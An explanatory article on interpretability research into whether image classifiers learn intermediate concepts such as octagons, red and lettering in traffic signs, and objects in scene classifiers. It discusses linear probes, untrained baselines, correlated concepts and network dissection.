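# Why image classifiers learn intermediate concepts such as octagons, colour and text

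## The claim and how a concept is read from a layer

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "stop sign", "no entry" or "speed limit 30". It learns from pictures labelled only with the correct class, but it often comes to represent simpler properties that help identify the class. For example, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) write in *Attack logics, not outputs* that a network trained only to recognise stop signs "may implicitly learn" to identify octagons, the colour red and the lettering.

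Dankworth and Schwalbe's short position paper, written for a workshop on formal verification, is mainly about attacks on logical rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They use the claim about learned concepts as a premise. They state it without qualification for networks in general, hedge it with "may" for the stop sign, and report no experiment on either. The four earlier works they cite here mainly support the next claim, that one can recover such concepts from a trained network. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) repeated the premise a year later in a longer paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*, and measured how well octagons, red and lettering can be read from traffic-sign networks.

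A concept, in this literature, is a property of an image that a person can name and label. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods, and the concepts it covers include whole objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, colours and kinds of scene. The interesting concepts are not among the network's output classes, such as body parts for a network that only detects pedestrians. A concept is task-related if its presence carries information about the label. Road signs are designed to contain many such concepts. The American stop sign, for example, is an octagon with the word STOP on it. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (Kim, Henson and colleagues, 2020) presents a catalogue, built to help people annotate signs, that describes each sign by its shape, colour, text and icons.

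The intuition behind the claim is that a network can lower its error by computing anything that separates stop signs from other signs, such as eight corners, red paint or four letters. Later layers can only use what earlier layers pass on, so one would expect these useful properties to appear in intermediate layers.

### Layers, units and activations

A network receives a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels as a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes a new list from the one it receives. Each unit in the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, adds a constant and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one channel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of the picture and produces a number for each position.

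A layer's activations are the numbers its units produce for a given picture. They change from picture to picture, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces the class scores, and the layers before it are intermediate layers. We can treat a layer's activations as coordinates, so that each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Schwalbe calls this the layer's latent space. The question about octagons then becomes where the pictures with octagons lie in that space.

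Training sets the weights. The network starts with random ones, computes its scores for a labelled picture and turns them into probabilities. A loss function measures the error; for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. A stop sign that gets a probability of 0.2 costs about 1.61, and one that gets 0.9 costs about 0.11. The training program then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. This collection of slopes is the gradient. The program computes it from the last layer backwards with the chain rule of calculus, because a weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it. Each weight θ then takes a small step against its own slope:

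θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. After many thousands of such steps on different pictures, weights have moved in every layer, including the first. No label described what any early unit ought to detect. The only signal that reached it was whether a change in its weights would have made the final answer less wrong.

That signal does not directly specify what form an intermediate layer should take. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) point out that the loss directly pushes only the last layer to arrange its inputs so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. Any such separation in earlier layers is a by-product. They were writing about the classes themselves, and the loss is even less directly connected to octagons because it contains no term for them.

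### The linear probe

To find out whether a layer carries a concept, researchers freeze the network and train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, on the layer's activations. For octagons, they run pictures with and without octagons through the network, record the activations at that layer, and train the probe to predict from them whether a picture contains an octagon. Alain and Bengio compare a probe to a thermometer because it measures one place in the network without changing the network.

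A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a layer with n activations, it reports the concept as present if

w·a + b > 0, where w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Here a is the list of activations, w is the probe's weights, and b is its constant. Only w and b change while the probe trains.

For example, a layer might have three activations, and training might give the octagon probe the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant b = −1. A photograph of a stop sign produces the activations (1.2, 0.3, 0.8). The probe computes 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5, which is above zero, so it detects an octagon. A photograph of a round speed-limit sign produces (0.4, 0.9, 1.0). The sum is then 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so the probe detects no octagon.

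The points where the sum is exactly zero form the boundary between the two answers. In the example, they satisfy 2a₁ − a₂ + 0.5a₃ = 1, which is the equation of a plane. With more activations, the boundary has more dimensions but stays flat. It divides the space into two half-spaces. Pictures whose activations fall on one side count as octagonal, and the rest do not.

The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary. If two points lie on the boundary, subtracting one equation from the other gives w·d = 0, where d is the difference between the points. The probe's score rises fastest in the direction of w, and researchers take this direction to represent "octagonal" in that layer. They call it a concept vector, or concept activation vector.

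A more powerful probe would recognise more, but it might do the recognising itself instead of reading what the layer had already worked out. No layer holds more information about the picture than the pixels did. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Z is computed from Y and Y from X, then Z contains no more information about X than Y does. A sufficiently capable probe could therefore find the octagon in the raw pixels without the network. The form of the information changes from layer to layer, and some forms are easier to use than others. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion in the savannah, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the photograph.

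They measured the same thing in ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A linear probe on the pixels got the class wrong 99 per cent of the time, while a probe on the last block of layers got it wrong 31 per cent of the time. The pixels already contained the information about the class, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract.

### Decodable, learned and used

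Saying that a network "has learned octagons" can mean that octagons can be decoded from a layer, that they can be decoded because of training, or that the network uses them to classify images. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the next.

A concept is decodable from a layer if a probe predicts it better than chance on pictures it wasn't trained on. A probe with enough weights can memorise its training pictures, so its accuracy on those doesn't count. The first layers of Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, have a few million activations each, and Alain and Bengio warn that a probe on so many numbers may overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

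The pictures also have to show the concept without the features that usually accompany it. If every octagon in the collection is red and has STOP on it, a probe trained to detect octagons may detect red instead. To avoid this, Dankworth and colleagues generated 7,227 artificial signs that freely mix shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. They then probed five networks trained on German traffic signs. They scored the probes using F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and reaches 1 when there are neither.

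| Concept | Lowest F1 among the five networks | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| Octagon | 0.988 | 1.0 |
| STOP lettering | 0.196 | 0.904 |

So red and the octagon are decodable almost without error, and the lettering only in some networks. (The low scores for lettering may owe something to the data, in which some symbols appear as few as 15 times.)

A linear probe that picks out octagons does not by itself show that training on sign names taught the networks about them, because a probe can also find useful features in a network with random weights. Each unit in such a network computes an arbitrary combination of the pixels and sets negative values to zero, and among many such combinations some will help the probe. The same caution applies to *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, in which Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) count a probe's success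 in separating examples of a concept as evidence that an ImageNet classifier has learned it.

Alain and Bengio saw this in a small network for handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, their probes' error in classifying the digit fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the random layers. Training improved the result at nearly every layer, but a good part of the readability came from the architecture alone.

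The untrained baseline is the score the same probe gets when it is trained on the same pictures but reads from a copy of the network with random weights. Only the difference between the trained network's score and this baseline is evidence of learning. The difference should be small for "red", since a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values already gets close to the answer, but it could be large for lettering.

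The traffic-sign measurements suggest that the baseline may matter for the octagon too. Dankworth and colleagues trained a second set of networks on signs with an added five-by-five-pixel square, coloured differently for each class. The square is a shortcut, a feature that reveals the label in training but is useless elsewhere. One of these networks, a vision transformer, had an F1 score of only 0.132 when naming signs in the original data, compared with 0.917 for its counterpart trained without the squares. The octagon probe still scored 0.998 on it, so the probe worked as well on a network that had largely failed to learn traffic signs as on one that had succeeded. The network may have learned shape in training anyway, but it seems at least as likely that octagons on artificial signs are easy to read from almost any layer. Running the same probes on networks with random weights would distinguish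 between the two explanations.

Earlier training can mislead in the same way. Lettering was easiest to read from VGG-16, which scored 0.904, while the other four networks scored no higher than 0.653. VGG-16 was also the only network trained on ImageNet before it was trained on traffic signs. To attribute its high score to the sign labels, one would also need a baseline score from VGG-16 after ImageNet training but before training on signs.

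How a concept's readability changes with depth is weaker evidence that training produced it. Konz and colleagues probed their classifier for snakes and for places where busy texture meets a smooth surface. The snake probe improved all the way through the network, whereas the texture probe did best in the middle layers and then got worse. Training very probably explains the snake result, because the concept combines 17 of the classes the network was trained to recognise. Its role in the texture result is less clear without the same curve from a random network. Konz and colleagues also removed up to 10,000 of the training images that mattered most to each concept and trained again, and the probes did no worse. They take this as a sign that the concept forms from a wide range of images, but a concept that owed little to training would also have survived the removal.

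An experimenter has to change the concept inside the network and watch the output to find out whether the network uses it, because a high score or a wide margin over the baseline is not enough to show that. The speed-limit sign from the example had activations of (0.4, 0.9, 1.0) and a probe score of −0.6. Adding one fifth of the concept vector moves the activations to (0.8, 0.7, 1.1) and raises the score to 0.45, so the probe now classifies the sign as an octagon. The experimenter then feeds the altered activations into the next layer and runs the rest of the network. If the score for "stop sign" goes up, the network responds to that direction.

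A change in a layer's activations can change the probe's classification without changing the network's answer. Suppose that everything after this layer depends only on the sum a₁ + 2a₂. The sum was 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 before the change and is 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2 after it, so the network's answer stays the same.

An experiment that pushes activations along the probe's weights and finds no effect does not quite rule out that the network uses octagons, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. In the example, the stop sign's activations differ from the speed-limit sign's by (0.8, −0.6, −0.2), which is not the direction of the concept vector, and the sum changes from 2.2 to 1.8 along that difference. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) bases its method on the distinction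 between these two directions. The decoding direction is used to locate a concept in the picture, but measuring how the prediction responds to more or less of the concept requires the encoding direction. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, also hold that activations alone are not enough to determine what drives an output, and instead analyse how much each hidden unit contributes to it.

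In real networks, too, the information that can be decoded differs from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The transformer divides the picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch at every layer, along with one extra token that collects the answer. Huang and Chang copied tokens from the run on one picture into the run on another, which is called activation patching, and trained linear probes on the same tokens to read the total count.

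In the final layers, the probes read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those tokens into another picture no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying a single shape's token from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern held over 20 pairs of pictures. The experiment is only weak evidence about stop signs, because it used one small network and artificial images, and the count is the label itself rather than a part of it like the octagon. It does show that a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use, and can miss information that the answer depends on.

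## Traffic-sign classifiers: digits, colours and the octagon

Researchers who look for concepts in sign classifiers mostly work with the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes. The pictures are close-ups taken roughly from the front, and Schwalbe gives their sizes as 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. Each picture is labelled with the name of its sign, but not with colour, shape or symbols. Those labels are easy to add because all signs of a class share one design, so every picture labelled as a stop sign, for example, can also be labelled as an octagon.

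In *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020) listed concepts for the benchmark. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues extended the list to 43 concepts, which happens to be the number of classes too. The concepts are four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols, including the word STOP. Their table marks which concepts a sign of each class must show. Both groups intended the concepts for networks trained with concept labels, but because the table describes the signs themselves, it also helps to work out what a network trained only on class names would need to learn.

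### What it takes to recognise a stop sign

Kronenberger and Haselhoff distinguish necessary concepts, which every sign of a class must have, from sufficient ones, which establish the class on their own. A German stop sign is a red octagon with a white rim and the word STOP. Here is how it compares with three other signs:

| Class | Mainly red | Octagonal | STOP | Round | Horizontal bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
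| Stop | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| No entry | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Speed limit 30 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Yield | no | no | no | no | no |

None of the other 39 classes is octagonal or has the word STOP on it. A network that could detect only octagons, or read only the word STOP, would therefore recognise every stop sign and never mistake another sign for one. Stop signs are red, but so is the no-entry sign, which is a red disc with a white bar. A network that relied on red would need something else to separate the two, such as whether the sign has a bar.

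A network could classify every stop sign correctly using the octagon alone, the lettering alone, or red plus some way of excluding no-entry signs, so it doesn't need to learn all three concepts. Learning more than one may still reduce its mistakes, because the lettering is probably illegible in a picture 15 pixels wide and the colour may be unclear in a badly lit one. We can't tell from high accuracy on stop signs which concepts a network has learned.

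Fewer concepts distinguish speed-limit signs from one another. The signs for 30 and 50 have the same shape and colours and both contain a zero, so among the listed concepts, only the digits 3 and 5 separate them. An accurate network must be sensitive to that difference in some form.

Whether a concept looks indispensable in such a table also depends on which other concepts its makers included. Heidemann and colleagues measure the distance between two classes by counting the concepts on which they differ. The yield sign's triangle points downwards and those of the warning signs point upwards, but the table at first had a single concept for "triangular". The yield sign was therefore at distance 1 from most of the warning signs, because it lacked only their symbol, and a network seemed to need to detect the symbol to tell them apart. When Heidemann and colleagues replaced "triangular" with separate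 concepts for the two directions, the distance rose to 3. Similarly, a network might tell 30 from 50 by the short vertical stroke at the top left of the 5, without having a detector for the digit 3.

### Probing for the digit 3

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation of Neural Networks* (2020), Schwalbe and Schels, who worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, looked for representations of digits inside a traffic-sign classifier. They wanted evidence for a safety case under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. They argue that a network needs to detect and distinguish digits to classify speed signs, so a safety case should include evidence that it does.

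They used 15 of the benchmark's classes, five of them speed limits, and scaled the images to 48 by 48 pixels. Their network had four convolutional blocks. Each block applied three-by-three filters, replaced negative results with zero and kept only the largest value in each two-by-two square. Two further blocks and an output layer turned the result into class scores. The network was trained with class labels alone and classified 98.2 per cent of the signs correctly.

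For each digit, Schwalbe and Schels combined all the pictures that contained it with a random sample of others, in a ratio of 7 to 3. They could mark the digit at a fixed place instead of outlining it in every photograph, because signs of the same class look alike. They trained a linear probe on the activations of the third convolutional layer, which form a grid of positions.

The probe covers a window three positions wide and four high. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the window is centred on the digit. Sliding the window across the grid produces a map of where the digit seems to be. Earlier researchers had probed one position at a time, but that was too narrow here, because the lower half of a 3 looks like the lower half of a 5. But with the usual step sizes for such layers, the larger window's activations depend on a patch of at least 26 by 30 pixels, more than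 half the picture in each direction. The probe can therefore also draw on the neighbouring zero and part of the red ring.

Schwalbe and Schels scored the map by its overlap with the digit's true position, using a measure called set intersection over union, or set IoU:

set IoU = (Σ T·M + 1) / (Σ (T + M − T·M) + 1)

Here T is 1 at the pixels where the digit is and 0 elsewhere, M is the probe's estimate for the same pixels, and the sums run over all the test pictures. The top of the fraction measures the area T and M share, and the bottom measures the area covered by either. Adding 1 to both keeps the fraction defined when T and M are 0 everywhere. If the digit covers 100 pixels and the probe marks 100 pixels, 64 of them correctly, the score is 65/137, or about 0.47. Pixels that the probe marks in pictures without the digit also lower the score.

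That is about the best the probe did for the digit 3. The result depended heavily on the loss function used to train the probe, and on whether its weights had first gone through a simpler exercise, telling windows that contain the digit from windows that do not. These are average scores over ten runs for the basic versions of the losses:

| Loss used to train the probe | With the preliminary exercise | Without it |
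|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Overlap on digit and background | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| Set IoU itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The network and layer were the same throughout, so a score of 0.025 reflects a badly trained probe rather than a missing concept. A low score in any other experiment that tried only one way of training the probe could have the same cause.

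A score of 0.47 is also better than it looks, because the measure penalises a probe that finds the digit but marks its position imprecisely. In the preliminary exercise, the probes only had to detect whether the digit was in the window, and they averaged 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is fairly good evidence that the digit can be decoded from the layer.

Schwalbe and Schels could also set more than half of a successful probe's weights to zero without lowering its score, and sometimes this raised the score. They suggest that the number of weights a probe needs may indicate how simply the network encodes a concept. The probe may also need fewer weights just because many of the activations in a window carry the same information.

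The paper reports no comparison with an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of this the network learned. Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers can be surprisingly good at recognising handwritten digits, and printed digits at a fixed place on a sign should be easier still. The experiment also does not show that the network uses the digit, because Schwalbe and Schels did not alter the digit's representation inside the network.

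### When the concept and the class coincide

The digit 3 poses another difficulty because it appears in the benchmark only on the sign for 30, so a picture contains a 3 exactly when it belongs to the class "speed limit 30". A probe trained to detect the digit may be detecting the class instead. Having the probe predict the digit's position doesn't help much, because the 3 is always in the same place on the sign.

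The octagon has the same problem. On the benchmark, a probe trained to detect octagons and a probe trained to detect stop signs get the same label for every picture. If they start from the same weights and see the pictures in the same order, they end up with identical weights. The octagon probe is likely to do well in the last layers of any accurate network, because those layers have to separate stop signs from everything else. From its success there, we would learn only that the network recognises stop signs, which we already knew.

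In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher measured how common such overlaps are by computing the correlation between the labels of every pair of concepts in the benchmark. The correlation is 1 if two concepts always appear together, 0 if their labels have no linear relationship, and negative if one concept tends to be absent when the other is present. The octagon and the word STOP are one of the most strongly correlated pairs because both appear only on the stop sign.

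They then compared a network's accuracy on pictures where two concepts agree (both present or both absent) with its accuracy on pictures that show only one of them. A network that has learned each concept separately should do about equally well on both groups. But the comparison requires pictures with both concepts, with neither, with only the first and with only the second. Just 18 of the 903 pairs in the benchmark have all four kinds. The octagon and STOP don't, because neither appears without the other. The octagon and red don't either, because although some red signs aren't octagonal, every octagonal sign is red.

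Of the 18 pairs, the digits 1 and 2 had the highest correlation, 0.64. The sign for 120 has both digits, the sign for 100 has only the 1, and the sign for 20 has only the 2. Heidemann and colleagues used concept labels to train networks to report each digit. The networks were less accurate about the 2 when only one of the digits was present, but their accuracy for the 1 hardly differed. This would suggest they had learned the 1 properly and the 2 less well.

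However, when the researchers edited the pictures to erase the 1, neither output changed much, not even the one that was supposed to report the 1. When they erased the 2, both outputs changed. The results also varied widely between networks, and in some of them neither digit seemed to matter. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that these networks relied on other features that accompany the digits. The check covered only a few examples, but the result is worrying because these networks were trained with explicit labels for the digits and still seem to have used other features to predict them. A probe trained on the same photographs could also rely on those features.

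The same researchers generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes so that they could control the correlation. Each picture contained two to four shapes from a set of six, and they chose how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They trained networks on these pictures and tested them on new ones in which the two shapes appeared independently. The networks recognised the torus reliably at every level of correlation, but their accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on the new pictures was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere.

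Accuracy sometimes fell for both shapes in a pair. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, it fell to 66.1 per cent for cubes and 78.4 per cent for spheres. Another network, trained at a correlation of 0.89 on half the data, failed to learn the icosphere properly, but an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal this.

Giving more weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.94. But this method needs pictures that show one concept without the other, and the benchmark has none for the octagon and the word STOP.

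### Pictures that break the tie

Researchers have to make the missing pictures. Kronenberger and Haselhoff did this for a similar case, the priority-road sign, which is the only square sign in the benchmark with yellow as its main colour. A classifier trained to recognise squares could learn to recognise yellow instead, so they generated square signs in other colours and other new combinations of colours, shapes and symbols. Artificial pictures ended up making up about 39 per cent of their data.

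For the stop sign, one needs pictures that have some of its concepts without the others. A probe's answers on them then depend on what it detects:

| Picture | Probe that detects octagons | Probe that detects red | Probe that detects STOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | yes | yes | yes |
| Yellow octagon with a 30 | yes | no | no |
| Red triangle with a 50 | no | yes | no |
| Blue diamond with STOP | no | no | yes |

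On the benchmark alone, the probes for octagons and for STOP would give the same answers in every row. They can be told apart on the artificial signs that Dankworth and colleagues generated for their probes. Each sign combines one of five shapes, one of five colour schemes and one symbol on a random background, and all shapes and colour schemes are equally common.

Dankworth and colleagues directly tested octagon, colour and text probes in sign classifiers trained only on class labels. Stop-sign detection does not easily explain the near-perfect octagon scores, because most of the octagons in the test had neither red paint nor the word STOP. The three concepts were not fully separated, however, because the researchers mixed in some of the original photographs, where the concepts appear together, to make the probes' data more like the networks' training data.

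The lower F1 scores for lettering than for the octagon don't show that the networks learned shapes better than text, because F1 depends on how common a concept is. A probe that always answered "yes" would score about 0.33 for a shape that appears in one picture in five, but only about 0.02 for a symbol that appears in one in a hundred. Even the lowest lettering score, 0.196, can therefore be well above chance. The training images also showed the word STOP only on red octagons, and some networks may be unable to recognise it elsewhere.

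Whether they learned either from the sign names is harder to say. The networks that Dankworth and colleagues trained with a coloured square as a shortcut offer a rough substitute for an untrained baseline. If learning to name signs is what makes STOP readable, the lettering probe should do worse on networks that became worse at naming signs. The table compares the two kinds of training, with all scores in F1:

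| Network | Naming signs, normal training | Naming signs, shortcut training | STOP probe, normal training | STOP probe, shortcut training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.522 | 0.596 | 0.164 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.653 | 0.411 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.296 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.689 | 0.904 | 0.977 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.196 | 0.500 |

Only LeNet-5 clearly fits the prediction. The vision transformer could barely classify signs any more, yet STOP became much easier to detect in it with a probe. M3 classified signs as well as before, but its lettering score fell. Probe scores for the number 30 show a similar pattern, rising from 0.165 to 0.293 in the vision transformer and from 0.384 to 0.843 in VGG-16, but falling from 0.357 to 0.130 in LeNet-5.

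Some of these differences may be noise, since M3's lettering score in particular varied greatly from run to run. The rise in the vision transformer is less likely to be noise. A network that can classify signs by a coloured square may discard fewer of the picture's other details, leaving more for a probe to detect. VGG-16 may also have kept more of what it had learned from ImageNet. Under either explanation, the sign names would have little to do with why a probe can detect the lettering.

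The octagon gives even less sign of depending on them, since its probe scored at least 0.974 on every one of the shortcut-trained networks.

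## Scene classifiers that come to detect objects

Unlike the octagon, which is tied to the stop sign, an object can appear in several kinds of scene. Beds appear in bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, and a bedroom also has lamps and windows. A unit that responds to beds in all these places is therefore not detecting a single scene class.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues looked for such units in AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. They used a version trained on Places, a collection of 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 scene classes, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", but not with the objects they contain. This version classified 50 per cent of new pictures correctly. They compared it with a version trained on ImageNet, whose pictures are labelled with objects and animals.

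### What people saw in the units

Zhou and colleagues first checked which objects the network's answers depended on. They started with pictures in which people had outlined every object, then deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least to the score for the correct scene. They stopped when the network misclassified the picture. The bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedrooms, but the wall in only 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. A bookcase remained in 96 per cent of the bookshops. So the answers depended on beds and bookcases, but the network could have recognised these from a loose collection of edges and textures, without any unit for "bed".

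To find out what each unit responds to, the researchers took the pictures that activated it most from a set of 200,000. They covered a small patch of each picture at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed each time. The patches that made a difference marked out the region the unit responded to. In the last convolutional layer, this region was about 72 pixels wide on average, although a unit in that layer can receive input from a region 195 pixels wide.

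They then showed the 60 strongest regions for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers described the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Workers could submit their answers only after rejecting three pictures that clearly did not belong. For about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the pictures fitted the theme.

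Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later asked new raters whether these descriptions were valid and published the counts for the Places network:

| Layer | Units | Valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
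| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours account for 63 per cent of the described units in the first layer and 6 per cent in the last, while objects go from 4 to 59 per cent. The simpler concepts never disappear, since the last layer still has 35 units for colours and textures. (The 2014 paper counted 115 units in the last layer that did not detect objects, compared with 142 here, probably because the new raters rejected some descriptions.)

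The network acquired more detectors for some objects than for others. Fifteen units in the last layer responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. The ImageNet network had fifteen units for dogs, which are common among its classes. Zhou and colleagues used 8,220 fully labelled scenes to compare two explanations for which objects get detectors. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared, and at 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which it was the most informative object. This supports the idea that a network learns concepts because they help it predict its labels, although common objects are presumably often informative too.

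### Matching units to concepts automatically

Human labelling is slow, and larger networks have many thousands of units, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the raters with Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 labelled pictures. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, 234 parts and 584 objects. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

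The method runs every picture through the network and records each unit's activations at every position. It then sets a separate threshold T for each unit, so that only 0.5 per cent of its activations are higher:

P(a > T) = 0.005

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, a unit produces a 13 by 13 grid of activations for each picture. That makes more than 10 million activations over the whole collection, of which about 50,000 exceed the threshold. The method enlarges each grid to the size of the picture and keeps the area above the threshold. This area, M, is where the unit "detects" something. The next step is to compare M with the area L that a concept occupies:

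IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

This score divides the shared area by the combined area, like the one Schwalbe and Schels used for digits, but it involves no trained probe. Each area is summed over all pictures that have labels of the same kind as the concept, such as object labels for "lamp".

For example, suppose there are just two pictures. In the first, a lamp covers 6 pixels and the unit marks 4 pixels, 3 of them on the lamp. The two areas share 3 pixels and together cover 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. The second picture has no lamp, but the unit marks 2 pixels, which adds nothing to the shared area and 2 to the combined area. The IoU is 3/(7 + 2), or about 0.33.

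The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. Bau and colleagues then count how many different concepts have at least one unit in a layer, so ten units for "dog" count once. They call this count the number of unique detectors.

Even the low cut-off of 0.04 is hard to pass for concepts that cover a large area, because the threshold on activations is strict. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label. If grey covered an eighth of all the pixels, a unit that marked only grey pixels would still score at most 0.005/0.125 = 0.04 and would fail. The method will therefore miss some colour units. Zhou and colleagues found that looser thresholds produced more labels for colours and textures. Two units that matched paintings and horses at the strict threshold both matched "brown" at a looser one.

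Human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for the last layer and 37 per cent for the first. They accepted 91 per cent of the human descriptions for the last layer and 82 per cent for the first. The automatic counts are therefore more reliable for objects than for the simple patterns in early layers.

The automatic method nevertheless found the same order by depth as the raters, with colours and textures early and more parts and objects late. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured this order in VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 kinds of scene. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 parts. Units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. These counts don't show how the later units are built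 from the earlier ones, which one can learn only from the weights between them.

### How the training task changes the detectors

If networks learn the concepts that help with their task, different tasks should produce different detectors. Bau and colleagues compared networks of the same design and found more unique detectors in those trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet. Scenes consist of objects, so object detectors should be especially useful for classifying scenes.

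Bau and colleagues also dissected networks trained without human labels, for example to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. The researchers suggest that units represent the concepts a task requires, but the colouring network is poor evidence for this because its grey input contains no colour to detect.

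Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because researchers can follow the same unit from one task to another. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the ImageNet version of AlexNet on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. The new concept often resembled the old one in shape, texture or colour. But 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still detected the same concept, so the new labels changed only part of what the network had learned.

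A network may not need class labels to develop object detectors. Bau and colleagues also dissected a network trained on unlabelled photographs to generate pictures of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts.

Training seems to produce the object detectors in scene classifiers. The 2017 comparison included an AlexNet with random weights, but the text gives no count for it. Snapshots of the Places network during training serve a similar purpose, because training starts from random weights. Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear in the last convolutional layer after about 10,000 steps of 256 pictures each, or roughly one pass through the photographs. Zhou and colleagues followed individual units and saw two switch from detecting roads to detecting cars and aeroplanes. These findings are better evidence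 of learning than the octagon probes.

### Rotating a layer's axes

A layer can represent a concept through a combination of units without having a single unit for it. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If so, finding a "bed" unit would be unremarkable, because almost any combination would match some concept.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Suppose the layer had only two units, one for beds and one for lamps. A picture of a bed produces the activations (4, 0), and a picture of a lamp produces (0, 4). Now replace the units with two new ones that compute

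(bed + lamp)/√2 and (lamp − bed)/√2.

The bed picture becomes (2.8, −2.8) and the lamp picture becomes (2.8, 2.8). The first new unit responds equally to both, so it detects neither, while the second still responds most to lamps. The layer no longer has a bed detector, although the two numbers together still separate beds from lamps.

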